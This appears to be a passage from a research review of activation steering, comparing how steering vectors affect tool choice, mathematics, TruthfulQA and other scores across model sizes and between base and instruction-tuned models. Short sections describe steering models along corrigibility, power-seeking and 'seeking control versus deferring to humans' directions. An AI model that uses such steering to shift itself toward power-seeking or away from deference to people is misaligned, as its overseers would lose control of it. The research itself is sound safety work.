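On the real APIs, the smallest models often did worst, but there was no clear trend from 4B upwards. Gemma 3 27B had the lowest airline score in its family, and Qwen 3 14B scored less than half as much as Qwen 3 8B on the retail set. Each score came from only 30 pairs, so much of this could be chance. The researchers also ran these tests on the same example requests they had used to build the vectors. ToolBench scores are further limited by the tool names, which come in groups of three that share a first token. Steering moved every model of 4B and above to the right group in at least 87% of pairs, but to the right tool in only about a third.

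The tool study also can't show whether later layers weaken the vector's effect more in larger models, because Wu and colleagues measured their size trend by steering at the last layer. They compared depths in only three models, of 4B to 8B, and all three were harder to steer from the middle of the network. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, steering switched 125 pairs at the last layer but only 53 at a layer halfway through.

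Last-layer steering may also be a poor guide to steering in general. At that layer, a vector that only raised the score of the target name's first token worked at least as well as the steering vector. In the middle layers, the steering vector worked better than this one, which suggests that it affects the choice of tool there, not just the first token of its name.

### Base and instruction-tuned versions on the tool test

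Wu and colleagues ran the 15-tool test on base models too. These are the numbers of switched pairs out of 210 for the Gemma 3 family:

| Size | Base | Instruction-tuned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 1B | 14 | 66 | 52 |
| 4B | 57 | 118 | 61 |
| 12B | 71 | 154 | 83 |
| 27B | 130 | 163 | 33 |

Excluding the 270M models, which could not do the task even without steering, the difference between the base and instruction-tuned models is smallest at 27B. This is partly because at most 165 pairs could be switched. The tuned 12B model had already switched 154, so the tuned 27B model could add at most 11, and it added 9. But the gap narrowed mostly because the base model switched 59 more pairs at 27B than at 12B. On a five-tool test at a steering strength of 1, the 27B base model switched in 58 of 60 trials and the tuned model in all 60. Instruction tuning therefore seems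 to matter less for this kind of steering as models grow, although a test without the 165-pair limit might show a larger remaining gap.

Base models also had a narrower range of useful strengths. On the 20-pair test, the 4B base model peaked at 80% at a strength of 1 and fell to 65% at a strength of 3, while the tuned version stayed at 100%.

One cause of the difference between tuned and base models may be how closely the steering vector lines up with the direction that raises the target name's score. The alignment was 1.5 to 1.9 times stronger in tuned models, so a vector of the same length raises the score more at the last layer. The researchers then took only the part of the vector that lay along this direction, stretched it to the full vector's length, and added it to the 4B Gemma and 8B Llama models. Both the base and tuned versions then produced the target's first token in 93% to 100%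 of pairs. The base models could make the switch, but the ordinary vector contained too little of the part that causes it. The comparison is imperfect because the tuned models received the request in their chat format and the base models received a bare prompt.

Base models seem to contain more information about the right tool than they use. On a separate function-calling benchmark, Gemma 3 4B base wrote the correct tool name for 3% of requests, while the researchers could read the right tool from its activations for 75%. The activations may simply record what the request is about, rather than reflect a large hidden ability to choose tools. A small text encoder that saw only the user's request, with no list of tools, identified the right tool 81% of the time.

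### Steering at 70B and above

Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, built software for reading and steering models that are too large for one GPU. They tested it on three sets of two-option questions, about corrigibility, self-awareness and power-seeking. As they raised the steering strength from −1.5 to 1.5, the preference for the target answer rose smoothly. The slope increased slightly with size in Llama 3.1, from 0.68 for the 8B model to 0.72 for the 70B, but decreased slightly in Qwen3, from 0.55 for the 14B model to 0.49 for the 32B.

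We can't conclude much from these slopes. The researchers scaled each vector to a length of 1, so a given strength added a vector of the same length in every model, however large the model's residual stream activations were. They also list layer 35 for all four models, which is a little before the middle of the 70B model and close to the end of the 14B one. Llama 3.1 8B has only 32 layers, so the entries for that model must contain an error. The caption of another table still has a note to replace dummy values with measured results.

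Desai and colleagues measured the preference for one answer letter over another. They did not measure test scores or grade the coherence of longer answers, and they left out steering strengths above 1.5, where they noticed some loss of fluency. Their experiment shows that ordinary steering can shift a 70B model's answers.

At least one published study reports steering effects in a frontier model. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa cites Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, who found linear directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that these directions affect its behaviour. A result from one model can't show a trend, but it is evidence against the idea that steering stops working altogether at that scale.

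### Whether larger models have cleaner representations

The usual explanation for good steering in large models rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activations. If a model has one direction for truth across all topics, the average difference between its activations on true and false statements about cities would point along that direction, and steering with this vector should also work on arithmetic. If the model instead has a separate direction for each topic, or mainly represents which words are present, the vector would fail on other topics.

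Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a direction separating true statements from false ones in Llama models of several sizes by plotting the models' activations. At small sizes, statements about which of two numbers is larger grouped by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In Llama 2 13B, true statements separated from false ones, but the direction for "larger than" was the opposite of the direction for "smaller than", so a vector computed from one set would push the other the wrong way. Marks and Tegmark concluded that models develop more general abstractions as they grow, possibly including truth.

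*From Directions to Cones* (2025) reports a similar pattern in Gemma and Qwen models with 1.5B to 7B parameters. The smaller models separated true from false statements less clearly, especially in later layers, and interventions on their representation of truth succeeded less often. The researchers suggest that this representation becomes clearer with scale, but they tested no model above 7B.

Newer work complicates the idea of a single truth direction. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) starts from a 2024 finding by Bürger and colleagues that truth occupies a subspace with several dimensions, even though models represent it consistently across affirmative and negated statements. One vector can still capture much of such a subspace, but a larger model wouldn't necessarily represent truth along a single direction.

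Even if representations do get cleaner, cleaner ones must also be easier to steer. Braun ranked 36 datasets by how well their vectors worked. In the best ones, the differences for individual pairs pointed in nearly the same direction as their average, and in the worst they were scattered or almost at right angles to it. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested the same idea on 38 datasets and six instruction-tuned models from 3B to 14B. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

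SNR = ‖v‖² / (Tr Σ₊ + Tr Σ₋)

Here ‖v‖ is the length of the steering vector, and the two terms in the denominator are the total variances of the activations for examples with and without the behaviour. The ratio is high when the two groups are far apart and each is compact. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76, and 0.74 after the researchers controlled for the dataset or for the layer. In five of the six models, the ratio predicted steerability better than the vector's length did. This comparison matters because a longer vector naturally gives a steeper response to steering strength, which could produce such a correlation by itself.

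To find out why the ratio works, Bhattarai and Alhanai made artificial activations with a known feature direction. The ratio correlated at 0.91 with how closely the computed vector matched that direction, so a clean separation probably means that averaging has found the right direction. They acknowledge that all of this evidence is correlational and that a third factor could cause both the separation and the steerability.

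Their study covers two sizes from each of three model families. The ratio predicted steering about equally well at both sizes (for example, 0.81 for Qwen 3 4B and 0.77 for Qwen 3 14B), so separation matters in both small and large models. The study does not test whether the ratio rises with size, which leaves open whether large models have more separation.

Billa provides the most direct evidence on that point, using a different measure of cleanness. This measure applies the model's final output step to the activations at each layer and counts how often the top word is already the right answer. From the smallest to the largest Pythia model, the average of the best layer's score rose from 5.5% to 11.8%, and steering's average effect on the probability of the target word rose from 1.1 to 3.7 percentage points. The best-layer score and the number of steerable concepts both levelled off between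 2.8B and 6.9B, so the trend may not extend to larger models.

Some of this rise may come from larger models knowing more answers. In Gemma 2 2B, the measure was between 47% and 95% on questions the model answered correctly, and between 0% and 17% on those it got wrong. Billa also found that, for steering to work, the direction had to line up with the model's output as well as separate the groups. A trained classifier could tell the groups apart at every layer with over 93% accuracy, yet steering at the early layers had no effect.

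In the tool study, the steering vector's direction also accounted for slightly more of the choice between tools in the larger model of each family. Wu and colleagues took two requests for different tools and moved the activations of one towards the other, but only along that direction. At about 70% of the network's depth, this produced 51% of the difference between the two tools' scores in Gemma 3 4B and 58% in the 12B version, and 52% in Qwen 3 4B and 61% in the 8B version. These differences between model sizes are only a hint, since they are small and come from at most 24 pairs of requests per model.

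Hao and colleagues saw something similar when they computed vectors from a single pair of descriptions, such as one about seeking control and one about deferring to humans. Adding these vectors shifted the answers to the two-option questions as intended in Llama 3 70B, but not in the 8B model. The effect was still weaker than that of vectors computed from the questions themselves. Perhaps the larger model uses the same direction for a description of power-seeking and for a question about it.

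If steering works better in larger models because their representations are cleaner, it should improve with size mainly for abstract concepts that small models represent badly. Refusal doesn't seem to be one of them. Billa found that Llama 3.2 1B Instruct already separates harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly at its middle layer, so a larger chat model can't separate them much better. The decline that Ali and colleagues measured in Llama 2 is therefore compatible with better steering of other concepts in larger models.

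## The view that gains depend on what post-training has left unused

A model asked questions in the usual way can score well below what it is able to do. On the third view, a steering vector can raise the score only by closing some of that gap. Base models have had little or no training in answering questions, so they show little of their ability and have a lot to gain. Instruction tuning closes part of the gap, which leaves less for steering. Model size matters indirectly, through how much ability a model has and how much of it post-training has already brought out.

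The view is only about how steering affects test scores. Wu and colleagues found the opposite order for tool switching, with instruction-tuned models switching more readily than base models, but a model can switch tools without giving more correct answers.

### Whether a vector can add anything new

In their bias-only study, Sinii and colleagues found that steered models often scored about as well as fully trained ones, and concluded that the models had the reasoning ability all along. This argument is partly circular, because similar scores support the conclusion only if vectors can't add ability, which the researchers assumed but did not test.

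A separate reason to believe the assumption is that steering adds the same vectors at every token of every problem, so they can't contain the solution to any particular one. The model's own weights still have to process the question and do the arithmetic.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used a related method that changes a model's weights instead of its activations. They trained only 13 numbers, which a fixed formula spread across the network. Reinforcement learning on these numbers, which take up 26 bytes, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Twenty-six bytes seem too few to store a method for solving word problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the weights and only the style of the answers had to change, for example by becoming longer.

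The size of that gain is less certain. In another table, Morris and colleagues list the same untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K, a figure they took from an earlier paper. Against that baseline, 91% is a gain of only about 3 points.

Even if steering vectors only strengthen abilities a model already has, this view requires a way to measure those abilities independently of steering, because otherwise "unused ability" just means whatever improvement steering produces.

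### Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning

Sinii and colleagues trained steering vectors at every layer of four models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model with extra training on mathematics. They compared steering to two other methods, training all the weights and LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the weights and trains small matrices alongside them. Unlike a steering vector, which is the same for every input, the change LoRA makes depends on the input. They tested each model on 500 problems per benchmark and averaged the results over eight sampled answers per problem.

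These are the Llama results when the training problems came from the same benchmark as the test:

| Test | Version | Unsteered | Steered | LoRA | All weights trained | Points gained by steering | Errors removed by steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Base | 1.08% | 70.36% | 74.24% | 76.49% | 69.3 | 70% |
| GSM8K | Instruct | 66.03% | 87.22% | 85.41% | 87.22% | 21.2 | 62% |
| MATH | Base | 0.76% | 22.05% | 24.32% | 27.39% | 21.3 | 21% |
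| MATH | Instruct | 32.51% | 50.81% | 50.40% | 52.39% | 18.3 | 27% |

On GSM8K the base model gained more than three times as many points as the instruction-tuned one, as the third view predicts. Much of the difference comes from the starting scores, since the instruction-tuned model had only 34 points left to gain. Steering removed 70% of the base model's errors and 62% of the instruction-tuned model's, which is a much smaller gap. On MATH the base model gained slightly more points, but steering removed a larger share of the instruction-tuned model's errors.

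The final scores are a better test of the view. If instruction tuning had only used up part of a fixed reserve of possible gains, steering should bring both versions to about the same score. But the steered base model ended 17 points below the steered instruction-tuned model on GSM8K and 29 points below it on MATH. On MATH, it also scored below the instruction-tuned model without steering.

Training all the base model's weights on MATH also left it at 27.39%, below the unsteered instruction-tuned model, so the limit isn't specific to steering. Instruction tuning must have given Llama some ability that the base model lacked, or brought out ability that this kind of reinforcement learning couldn't reach. Either way, it did more than use up part of what steering could have gained, and the instruction-tuned model still had 18 points to gain.

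Qwen2.5-1.5B started almost as low on MATH as the Llama base model, at 1.51%, but steering raised its score to 51.39%. It gained 50 points, while the Llama model, which is more than five times its size, gained 21. We therefore can't judge how much unused ability a model has from a low starting score, or from its size when comparing different model families. Pretraining data may matter more. Morris and colleagues also found that Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, and they mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems.

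Steering sometimes fell short of full training, for instance by 6.6 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K. LoRA usually closed most of the gap, but it closed less than half for the Llama base model on MATH. This contradicts Sinii and colleagues' statement that LoRA always closes the gap. They tried only a narrow range of training settings, so some of these gaps could come from a badly chosen setting rather than a limit on what vectors can do.

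### How much of the gain is answer format

The bias-only study gave credit only for boxed answers, so the Llama base model's 1.08% on GSM8K is a poor measure of its arithmetic. Some of the 69-point gain almost certainly comes from learning to box its answers.

Answer format can account for much of a measured gain, even in models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and no steering. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) compares such models with their base versions on multiple-choice questions unlike the ones they trained on. In one example, both versions choose B, but the base model writes "B) 5 m/s" and the trained model puts B in a box. A scoring program that reads only boxes marks the base model wrong. The gain from training was 30.6 points with that program and 9.8 points with one that also reads answers in the text, so about two thirds of the reported gain came from answer format. The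 proportion could be quite different for steered models on mathematics problems, but the bias-only study used the same kind of scoring rule.

Results across the two benchmarks also suggest that the vectors learn something fairly general. In the Llama base model, vectors trained on GSM8K raised the MATH score to 22.81%, slightly more than vectors trained on MATH itself. If the vectors mainly brought out skill at competition problems, training on those problems should have helped more. But the reverse transfer was much weaker. Vectors trained on MATH raised the GSM8K score to only 45.24%, against 70.36% for vectors trained on GSM8K. Both benchmarks required the same boxed answer format, so format can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps the base model solved so few MATH problems during training that it rarely received a reward to learn from.

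#### The first word of the answer

In the follow-up study, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, the last-layer vector that promotes "To" raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on six mathematics tests from 14.3% to 29.4%. This increase is about half the gain from training all the weights.

Sinii and colleagues got about three quarters of this gain without steering, by adding "To" to the prompt. The prompt already included instructions to reason step by step and box the answer, so the word added no information about the task. The model probably continued it into a sentence such as "To solve this problem, we need to…", after which it was more likely to work through the problem in full. A model can't learn mathematics from one word, so this part of the gain must come from ability it already had.

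But vectors at all layers raised the same model's score to 42.9%, a gain of 28.6 points, and "To" accounts for only 10 or 11 of those points. A single vector at layer 14, halfway through the network, reached 40.0%. Sinii and colleagues couldn't trace the effect of such middle-layer vectors to any one part of the model. The vector at the second-to-last layer favoured line breaks and the symbols that start a Python comment. It also made words like "calculations" more likely in place of "solution", which Sinii and colleagues suggest may stop the model from ending its answer too early.

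In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the last-layer vector mainly promoted "Step" as the first word, and it helped much less, raising the average from 11.7% to 14.7%. An instruction-tuned model has already learned how to begin an answer, so it makes sense that a better first word would help it less, but the two models also come from different families.

#### Less random answers

Part of the gain arises because training makes likely tokens even more likely, rather than because it changes format or reasoning. This can raise the score because Sinii and colleagues usually sampled tokens at random, which can derail a long calculation. Always choosing the most probable token has much the same effect without steering.

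In the follow-up study, the unsteered instruction-tuned Llama model scored 34.6% on MATH with random sampling and 52.5% when it always took the most probable token. The steered score in the bias-only study was 50.81%, so the 18-point gain in the table above is no larger than what the unsteered model gains from a change of sampling method. The two studies may have used different prompts, but that is unlikely to explain such a close match. In the follow-up, vectors trained on another set of problems raised the score to 57.6%, which is 23 points above the unsteered score with random sampling but only 5 above the unsteered score with the most probable token.

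Over the six tests, the two models compare as follows:

| Model | Unsteered, random sampling | Unsteered, most probable token | Steered, random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.3% | 24.8% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 11.7% | 21.5% | 25.8% |

The base Qwen model still gained 18 points when measured from the higher unsteered score, while the instruction-tuned Llama model gained 4. The third view would predict this difference, though again it could be due to the model family.

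#### What the base model could already do

Testing the third view requires an independent measure of what post-training has left unused, and majority voting provides one. The unsteered model answers the same question many times, and its most common answer counts as its final one. If that answer is right, the model already produces the right answer more often than any other.

In *Label-Free Steering*, Vakada, Li and Ji (2026) trained steering vectors without correct answers by rewarding the model for agreeing with its own majority vote. On 500 MATH problems, steering raised the base model Qwen2.5-7B from 45.9% to 76.7%. Voting alone, with no steering or training, reached 73.4%, so the base model could already match 27.5 of the 30.8 points gained if given enough attempts. Some of these points may still reflect answer format, because a vote can count one readable answer even if many others are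 unreadable.

Steering beat voting by a wider margin in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, raising the score from 56.0% to 79.5%, while voting reached only 65.5%. A vector can evidently help the model reach answers that weren't previously its most common ones. Those answers may still have been among its less common ones, so this doesn't show that steering added a new ability.

Vakada and colleagues trained the vectors on the same 500 problems they used for testing, which could have inflated these gains. But when they applied the vectors to 4,500 other MATH problems, Qwen2.5-7B's score still rose from 46.3% to 70.9%, so most of the improvement was not specific to the training problems.

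### Moving vectors between base and instruction-tuned models

If instruction tuning leaves a model's useful directions in place, vectors trained on the base model should also work in the instruction-tuned version. Sinii and colleagues tested this in their follow-up by exchanging vectors between models of the same family and size. Their scores, again averaged over six mathematics tests, also give three more comparisons of base and instruction-tuned models:

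| Model | Unsteered | With its own vectors | With the other version's vectors | Share of its own gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B base | 0.5% | 22.7% | 9.0% | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B Instruct | 13.4% | 23.8% | 23.2% | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 12.0% | 36.4% | 20.8% | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 35.8% | 38.9% | 37.5% | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 0.9% | 9.2% | 3.2% | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3.3% | 21.8% | 17.0% | 0.74 |

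The Qwen results fit the simple version of the third view almost exactly. Steering brings the base and instruction-tuned versions to nearly the same score: 22.7% and 23.8% at 1.5B, and 36.4% and 38.9% at 7B. On these tests, instruction tuning seems to have already provided part of the gain that steering can produce.

In these pairs, the effect of size also seems to depend on post-training. The base models gained about as much at 1.5B (22 points) as at 7B (24), while the instruction-tuned models gained 10 points at 1.5B but only 3 at 7B. The limit at 100% doesn't explain this drop, because the 7B instruction-tuned model still had 64 points to gain, and steering removed a smaller share of its errors (5%, against 12% at 1.5B). A researcher who tested only the instruction-tuned models would conclude that steering weakens with size, which the base models' results don't support. However, two sizes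 from one family are a small sample, and the 7B base model's unsteered average varied by about 6 points between runs.

Llama is again an exception, with the instruction-tuned version gaining 18 points and the base version only 8. This is partly because Sinii and colleagues prompted both versions with a plain-text script of a conversation between a user and an assistant, instead of the kind of chat format instruction-tuned models normally receive. The script hid much of the instruction-tuned model's ability. With a chat format, that model scored 11.8% unsteered and 26.1% with its own vectors. This 14-point gain is still larger than the base model's.

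#### What the transfers say about shared directions

Vectors from base models kept 0.55 to 0.94 of the gain in instruction-tuned models, while vectors from instruction-tuned models kept only 0.28 to 0.38 in base models. On the third view, this is because a base model's vectors have to correct everything, including how to begin and present an answer. An instruction-tuned model already does some of this, so its vectors correct less and lack the corrections that matter most in a base model.

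Sinii and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning largely preserves the directions that improve mathematics scores. The transfer to Qwen2.5-1.5B Instruct is good evidence for this, as the model gained 9.8 points from the base model's vectors, compared with 10.4 from its own. The 7B result is weaker than it looks, because the 0.55 reported there is a gain of 1.7 points out of 3.1.

In Llama, the transfer depended entirely on the prompt format. The 0.74 figure comes from the plain-text script, the same format used to train the base model's vectors. When Sinii and colleagues switched the instruction-tuned model to a chat format, adding the base model's vectors changed its score from 11.81% to 11.66%, so the gain disappeared. The vectors may mainly have helped the model handle the unfamiliar script. The Qwen models all used one chat format, so the same problem could affect their transfers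 without showing up in the scores.

A successful transfer means that the second model's layers still respond usefully to the first model's vectors, but not that the two models' own vectors point the same way, because quite different vectors can give similar gains. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained eight sets of vectors for one 1.5B model, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. The first set scored 67.5% on a science test and the eighth still scored 62.0%. But when Sinii and colleagues tried something similar at two single layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, each additional vector at right angles to the others did worse. Measuring the angles between the base and instruction-tuned models' vectors would test more directly whether the two models share directions.

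### Evidence from newer and larger models

In 2026, several studies extended this work to newer models, though none compared steering in the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model. Cai and colleagues used the largest models, up to Qwen3 14B. They trained each model with reinforcement learning, then froze the original and trained one vector at each of 16 layers to make it imitate the trained version. These vectors recovered over 85% of the gain from reinforcement learning on most of the tasks, which covered mathematics, science, programming and following instructions. The Qwen3 models had already been through post-training, so vectors could still improve models after that stage.

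The method worked much less well when the teacher, the model being imitated, had not been produced by reinforcement learning, and some of these runs failed completely. When the model and its teacher were very different, training all the weights worked best, followed by LoRA and then steering. This fits the idea that a vector can bring out abilities a model already has but can't give it another model's. Cai and colleagues' more mechanical explanation could also be true. They say that imitating a very different model requires different corrections for different inputs, whereas a fixed vector always makes the same one.

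Vakada and colleagues also steered instruction-tuned models that accept images or sound. On four tests these models gained between 3.5 and 5.9 points, far less than the 31 points the base model Qwen2.5-7B gained on MATH. The tests are too different for a direct comparison, but training all the weights with the same rewards didn't do much better, with gains of 1 to 9 points. Apparently this kind of training had little to bring out in these models, whatever the method. Some of the gain also came from better formatting, since on a test about diagrams the steered model gave fewer answers that the official scoring program couldn't read.

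Another way to test the third view is to steer a model whose training has already used the vectors. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports an experiment that added steering vectors during training so that the weights would learn from their effect. Steering the finished model as well eliminated the gain instead of increasing it. This would be expected if training had already used up the benefit the vectors could provide, although the additional steering may also have pushed the activations too far.

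Two of the studies also compared model sizes. Cai and colleagues found that the later sets of right-angled vectors stayed closer to the first in performance in larger models, which suggests that larger models offer more ways to reach the same improvement. Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer trained numbers to get most of the benefit of full training. On six mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct got 29% of the full gain with 16 trained numbers, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 66% with 13. The full gain was about 15 points for both models, so the larger model was easier to improve with a tiny change but did not have a larger possible gain.

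## Truthfulness and knowledge scores from small to large models

Steering researchers have used TruthfulQA longer than any other benchmark, and one team has used it to compare four sizes of the same model, from 7B to 65B. Gains on this benchmark should shrink with model size if larger models are harder to steer, and hold steady or grow if they are not. If steering works by drawing out ability that a model has but doesn't use, a base model should gain more than its instruction-tuned version.

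Researchers score TruthfulQA in several ways. When the model writes its own answers, a judge, usually another language model, grades each answer for truth and informativeness. The truth score is the percentage of true answers. The combined score multiplies this by the percentage of informative answers, so a model can't do well by declining to answer. The usual score for the multiple-choice version, MC1, is the percentage of questions on which the model gives the one true option a higher probability than any false option.

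### Early results at 7B and 13B

Much of this work follows a method from *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), which steers individual attention heads instead of the whole residual stream. For each head, they trained a small classifier, called a probe, to tell true answers from false ones. They then shifted the output of the 48 heads with the most accurate probes in the truthful direction while the model wrote its answers.

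All the models had 7B parameters. Steering doubled the truthfulness score of Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 1 7B, from 32.5% to 65.1%. Alpaca and Vicuna, another tuned version, both gained more than the base model, the opposite of what the unused-ability view predicts. But steering added only 1.9 points when the base model's prompt contained example questions with good answers (a few-shot prompt).

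Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, steered two sizes of Llama 2 Chat. They ran the model on ordinary instructions together with a request for either a truthful or an untruthful answer, and built their vectors from the differences in activations. These are the MC1 scores:

| Method | 7B Chat | Points gained | 13B Chat | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 31.0% | – | 35.9% | – |
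| Activation addition | 33.7% | 2.7 | 38.8% | 2.9 |
| Reading vector | 34.1% | 3.1 | 42.4% | 6.5 |
| Contrast vector | 47.9% | 16.9 | 54.0% | 18.1 |

Activation addition is a variant of the early single-pair method, and the reading vector is the main direction among many differences in activations. Both stay the same for every question, but the contrast vector changes because the researchers run each test question with both requests and take the difference. This method needs more than three times the usual computation and accounts for most of the gap between 3 and 17 points.

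Every method gained at least as much at 13B as at 7B, but the two sizes are close together. Zou and colleagues did not steer the 70B version. They did test all three sizes by only reading the activations, and in their best runs they picked the true option 58.9% of the time at 7B, 54.2% at 13B and 69.8% at 70B. The 70B model's ordinary MC1 score was only 29.9%, so its activations held much more information about the truth than its answers showed.

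If steering could turn all of that information into correct answers, the 70B model would gain about 40 points, more than either smaller model. With the contrast vector, the 13B model scored 54.0%, close to its reading score of 54.2%. In the 7B model, the vector closed only about 60% of the gap to the reading score. Two models are too few to tell whether the 70B model would have behaved like the 13B one.

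### Adaptive steering from 7B to 65B

Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Activation Steering*, made the comparison across four sizes. Their method, ACT, also steers attention heads along directions learned by probes, but it uses several directions and adjusts the strength as the model writes. They first compute, for each training question, the difference between activations on true and on false answers, and sort the questions into clusters with similar differences. Each cluster gets its own probes. The change to a selected head is then:

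a′ = a + α(1 − p + β)v

Here a is the head's output and v is the cluster's steering vector, which in most of their experiments is the probe's weights. The value p, between 0 and 1, is the probe's estimate of how likely the current activation is to be truthful, and α and β are constants the researchers tune. When the activation already looks truthful, p is close to 1 and the method adds little.

On Llama 1 7B, ACT raised the truth score from 24.0% to 58.0% and the combined score from 23.1% to 42.3%. Human graders saw a smaller improvement in truth, from 23.4% to 47.9%.

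#### "I have no comments"

When steered, larger models more often wrote truthful but uninformative answers such as "I have no comments". Wang and colleagues concluded that steering methods do not scale effectively beyond 7B parameters, and noted that Li and colleagues had posted similar results on GitHub. The main text of Wang and colleagues' paper gives no scores for the larger models when steered, so it is hard to tell how bad the problem was.

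This failure differs from the resistance that the first view describes. A vector learned from TruthfulQA's answers can point towards caution as well as accuracy. A larger model that starts declining to answer has responded strongly to the vector, but not in the way the researchers wanted.

Some of the largest models may also have received lighter steering. A version of Llama 2 70B Chat on Hugging Face has inference-time intervention built in, applied to 48 heads at a strength of 15, the same settings as in the 7B work. Those 48 heads are about 5% of the heads in a 7B model but under 1% in the 70B model. This could explain a weak effect at 70B, but not a rise in non-answers.

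#### Gains with example answers in the prompt

Wang and colleagues found that few-shot prompts reduced the problem, so they used them at all four sizes of Llama 1. In the table below, each arrow points from the unsteered score to the steered score. The percentage of informative answers is the combined score divided by the truth score.

| Size | Truth score | Gain | Combined score | Gain | Informative answers | MC1 gain |
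|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 43.2% → 54.2% | 11.0 | 39.5% → 46.6% | 7.1 | 91% → 86% | 0.4 |
| 13B | 51.3% → 67.0% | 15.7 | 43.4% → 46.0% | 2.6 | 85% → 69% | 2.3 |
| 33B | 52.0% → 65.2% | 13.2 | 42.8% → 49.6% | 6.8 | 82% → 76% | 2.3 |
| 65B | 58.1% → 72.3% | 14.2 | 48.8% → 50.4% | 1.6 | 84% → 70% | 0.8 |

Whether steering appears to get stronger or weaker with model size depends on the metric. On the truth score, all three larger models gained more than the 7B one, and the share of errors removed rose from 19% at 7B to 34% at 65B. On the combined score, the 65B model gained the least, and the share of errors removed fell from 12% to 3%. On MC1, the two middle sizes gained the most.

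Even the gain in the combined score doesn't decline steadily with model size. The 33B model gained almost as much as the 7B model, and the 13B model gained only slightly more than the 65B model. Steering cut informative answers by about 15 points in the 13B and 65B models, compared with about 6 in the other two, so perhaps the chosen strength was slightly too high for them. Chance could also account for part of the pattern, since the 65B model's gain of 1.6 points is only about 13 questions.

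The truth scores are harder to reconcile with the idea that large models dampen the effect of a steering vector. Steering made 14% more of the 65B model's answers true, even though it started with a higher score than the smaller models. Steering also made the larger models give more non-answers. The vector still affects these models, so the problem is with what it represents.

#### How much the prompt and the method matter

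The few-shot prompt raised the score about as much as steering did. With vectors learned from only 40 examples, ACT raised the combined score of Llama 1 7B from 23.0% to 39.1%. The prompt alone gave 39.5%, and the two together gave 46.6%. Steering added 16 points without the prompt and 7 with it, so about half of its gain overlapped with the gain from a few example answers. In this test, inference-time intervention with the prompt scored 39.4%, no better than the prompt alone.

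The gain also depends far more on the method than on model size. Wang and colleagues tried several methods on Llama 1 7B, training on half of the benchmark's questions and tuning each method separately. Random vectors raised the combined score by 0.6 points, the method of Zou and colleagues by 2.3, inference-time intervention with probe directions by 4.5, and ACT by 19.2. *Truth Forest* (2023), whose method uses several orthogonal probes, reports a rise from 29.6% to 63.2% on the same model. Its baseline is different, so the scoring was not identical, but a gain of nearly 34 points at 7B is still well outside the range that Wang and colleagues found between 7B and 65B.

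### Base and instruction-tuned models

Wang and colleagues also applied ACT, without few-shot prompts, to base and instruction-tuned models of 7B. Alpaca and Vicuna both come from Llama 1 7B. These are the combined scores:

| Model | Training | Unsteered | Steered | Points gained | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | Base | 23.1% | 42.3% | 19.2 | 25% |
| Alpaca | Instruction-tuned | 35.1% | 44.5% | 9.4 | 14% |
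| Vicuna | Instruction-tuned | 46.5% | 52.3% | 5.8 | 11% |
| Llama 2 | Base | 31.1% | 38.1% | 7.0 | 10% |
| Llama 2 Chat | Instruction-tuned | 48.6% | 65.5% | 16.9 | 33% |

The Llama 1 results fit the unused-ability view well, because the base model gained the most and the tuned version with the highest starting score gained the least. The Llama 2 results contradict it, because the chat model started 17 points higher than the base model and still gained more than twice as much.

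Much of the chat model's advantage comes from informativeness. Steering raised the chat model's truth score by 11.5 points and the base model's by 8.2, a fairly small difference. But it also raised the chat model's share of informative answers from about 79% to 89%, while the base model's share stayed near 90%. Steering seems to have made the chat model less evasive, the opposite of its effect on the larger Llama 1 models.

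Alpaca gained only 9.4 points in the ACT study, against 32.6 in the study by Li and colleagues, although ACT is the stronger method in direct comparisons. Li and colleagues also found larger gains in Alpaca and Vicuna than in base Llama 1, while the ACT study found the reverse. Wang and colleagues used a newer judge model in the ACT study because OpenAI had withdrawn the ones that Li and colleagues used. The percentages in the ACT study's abstract need care because they are relative improvements, and the figure for Llama 3 refers to the combined score while the others refer to the truth score.

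#### A newer comparison of paired models

In *REAL*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2026) steered two base models and their instruction-tuned versions on TruthfulQA and reported MC1, which needs no judge. Their method changes the way attention heads are chosen. For each head, they train a small network to compress its activations into a short code, then test how well the codes separate true answers from false ones. They steer the 48 heads with the best separation, using ordinary mean-difference vectors, and apply stronger steering to heads with higher separation.

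| Model | Unsteered | Inference-time intervention | REAL | Points gained by REAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B base | 26.9% | 32.9% | 39.3% | 12.4 |
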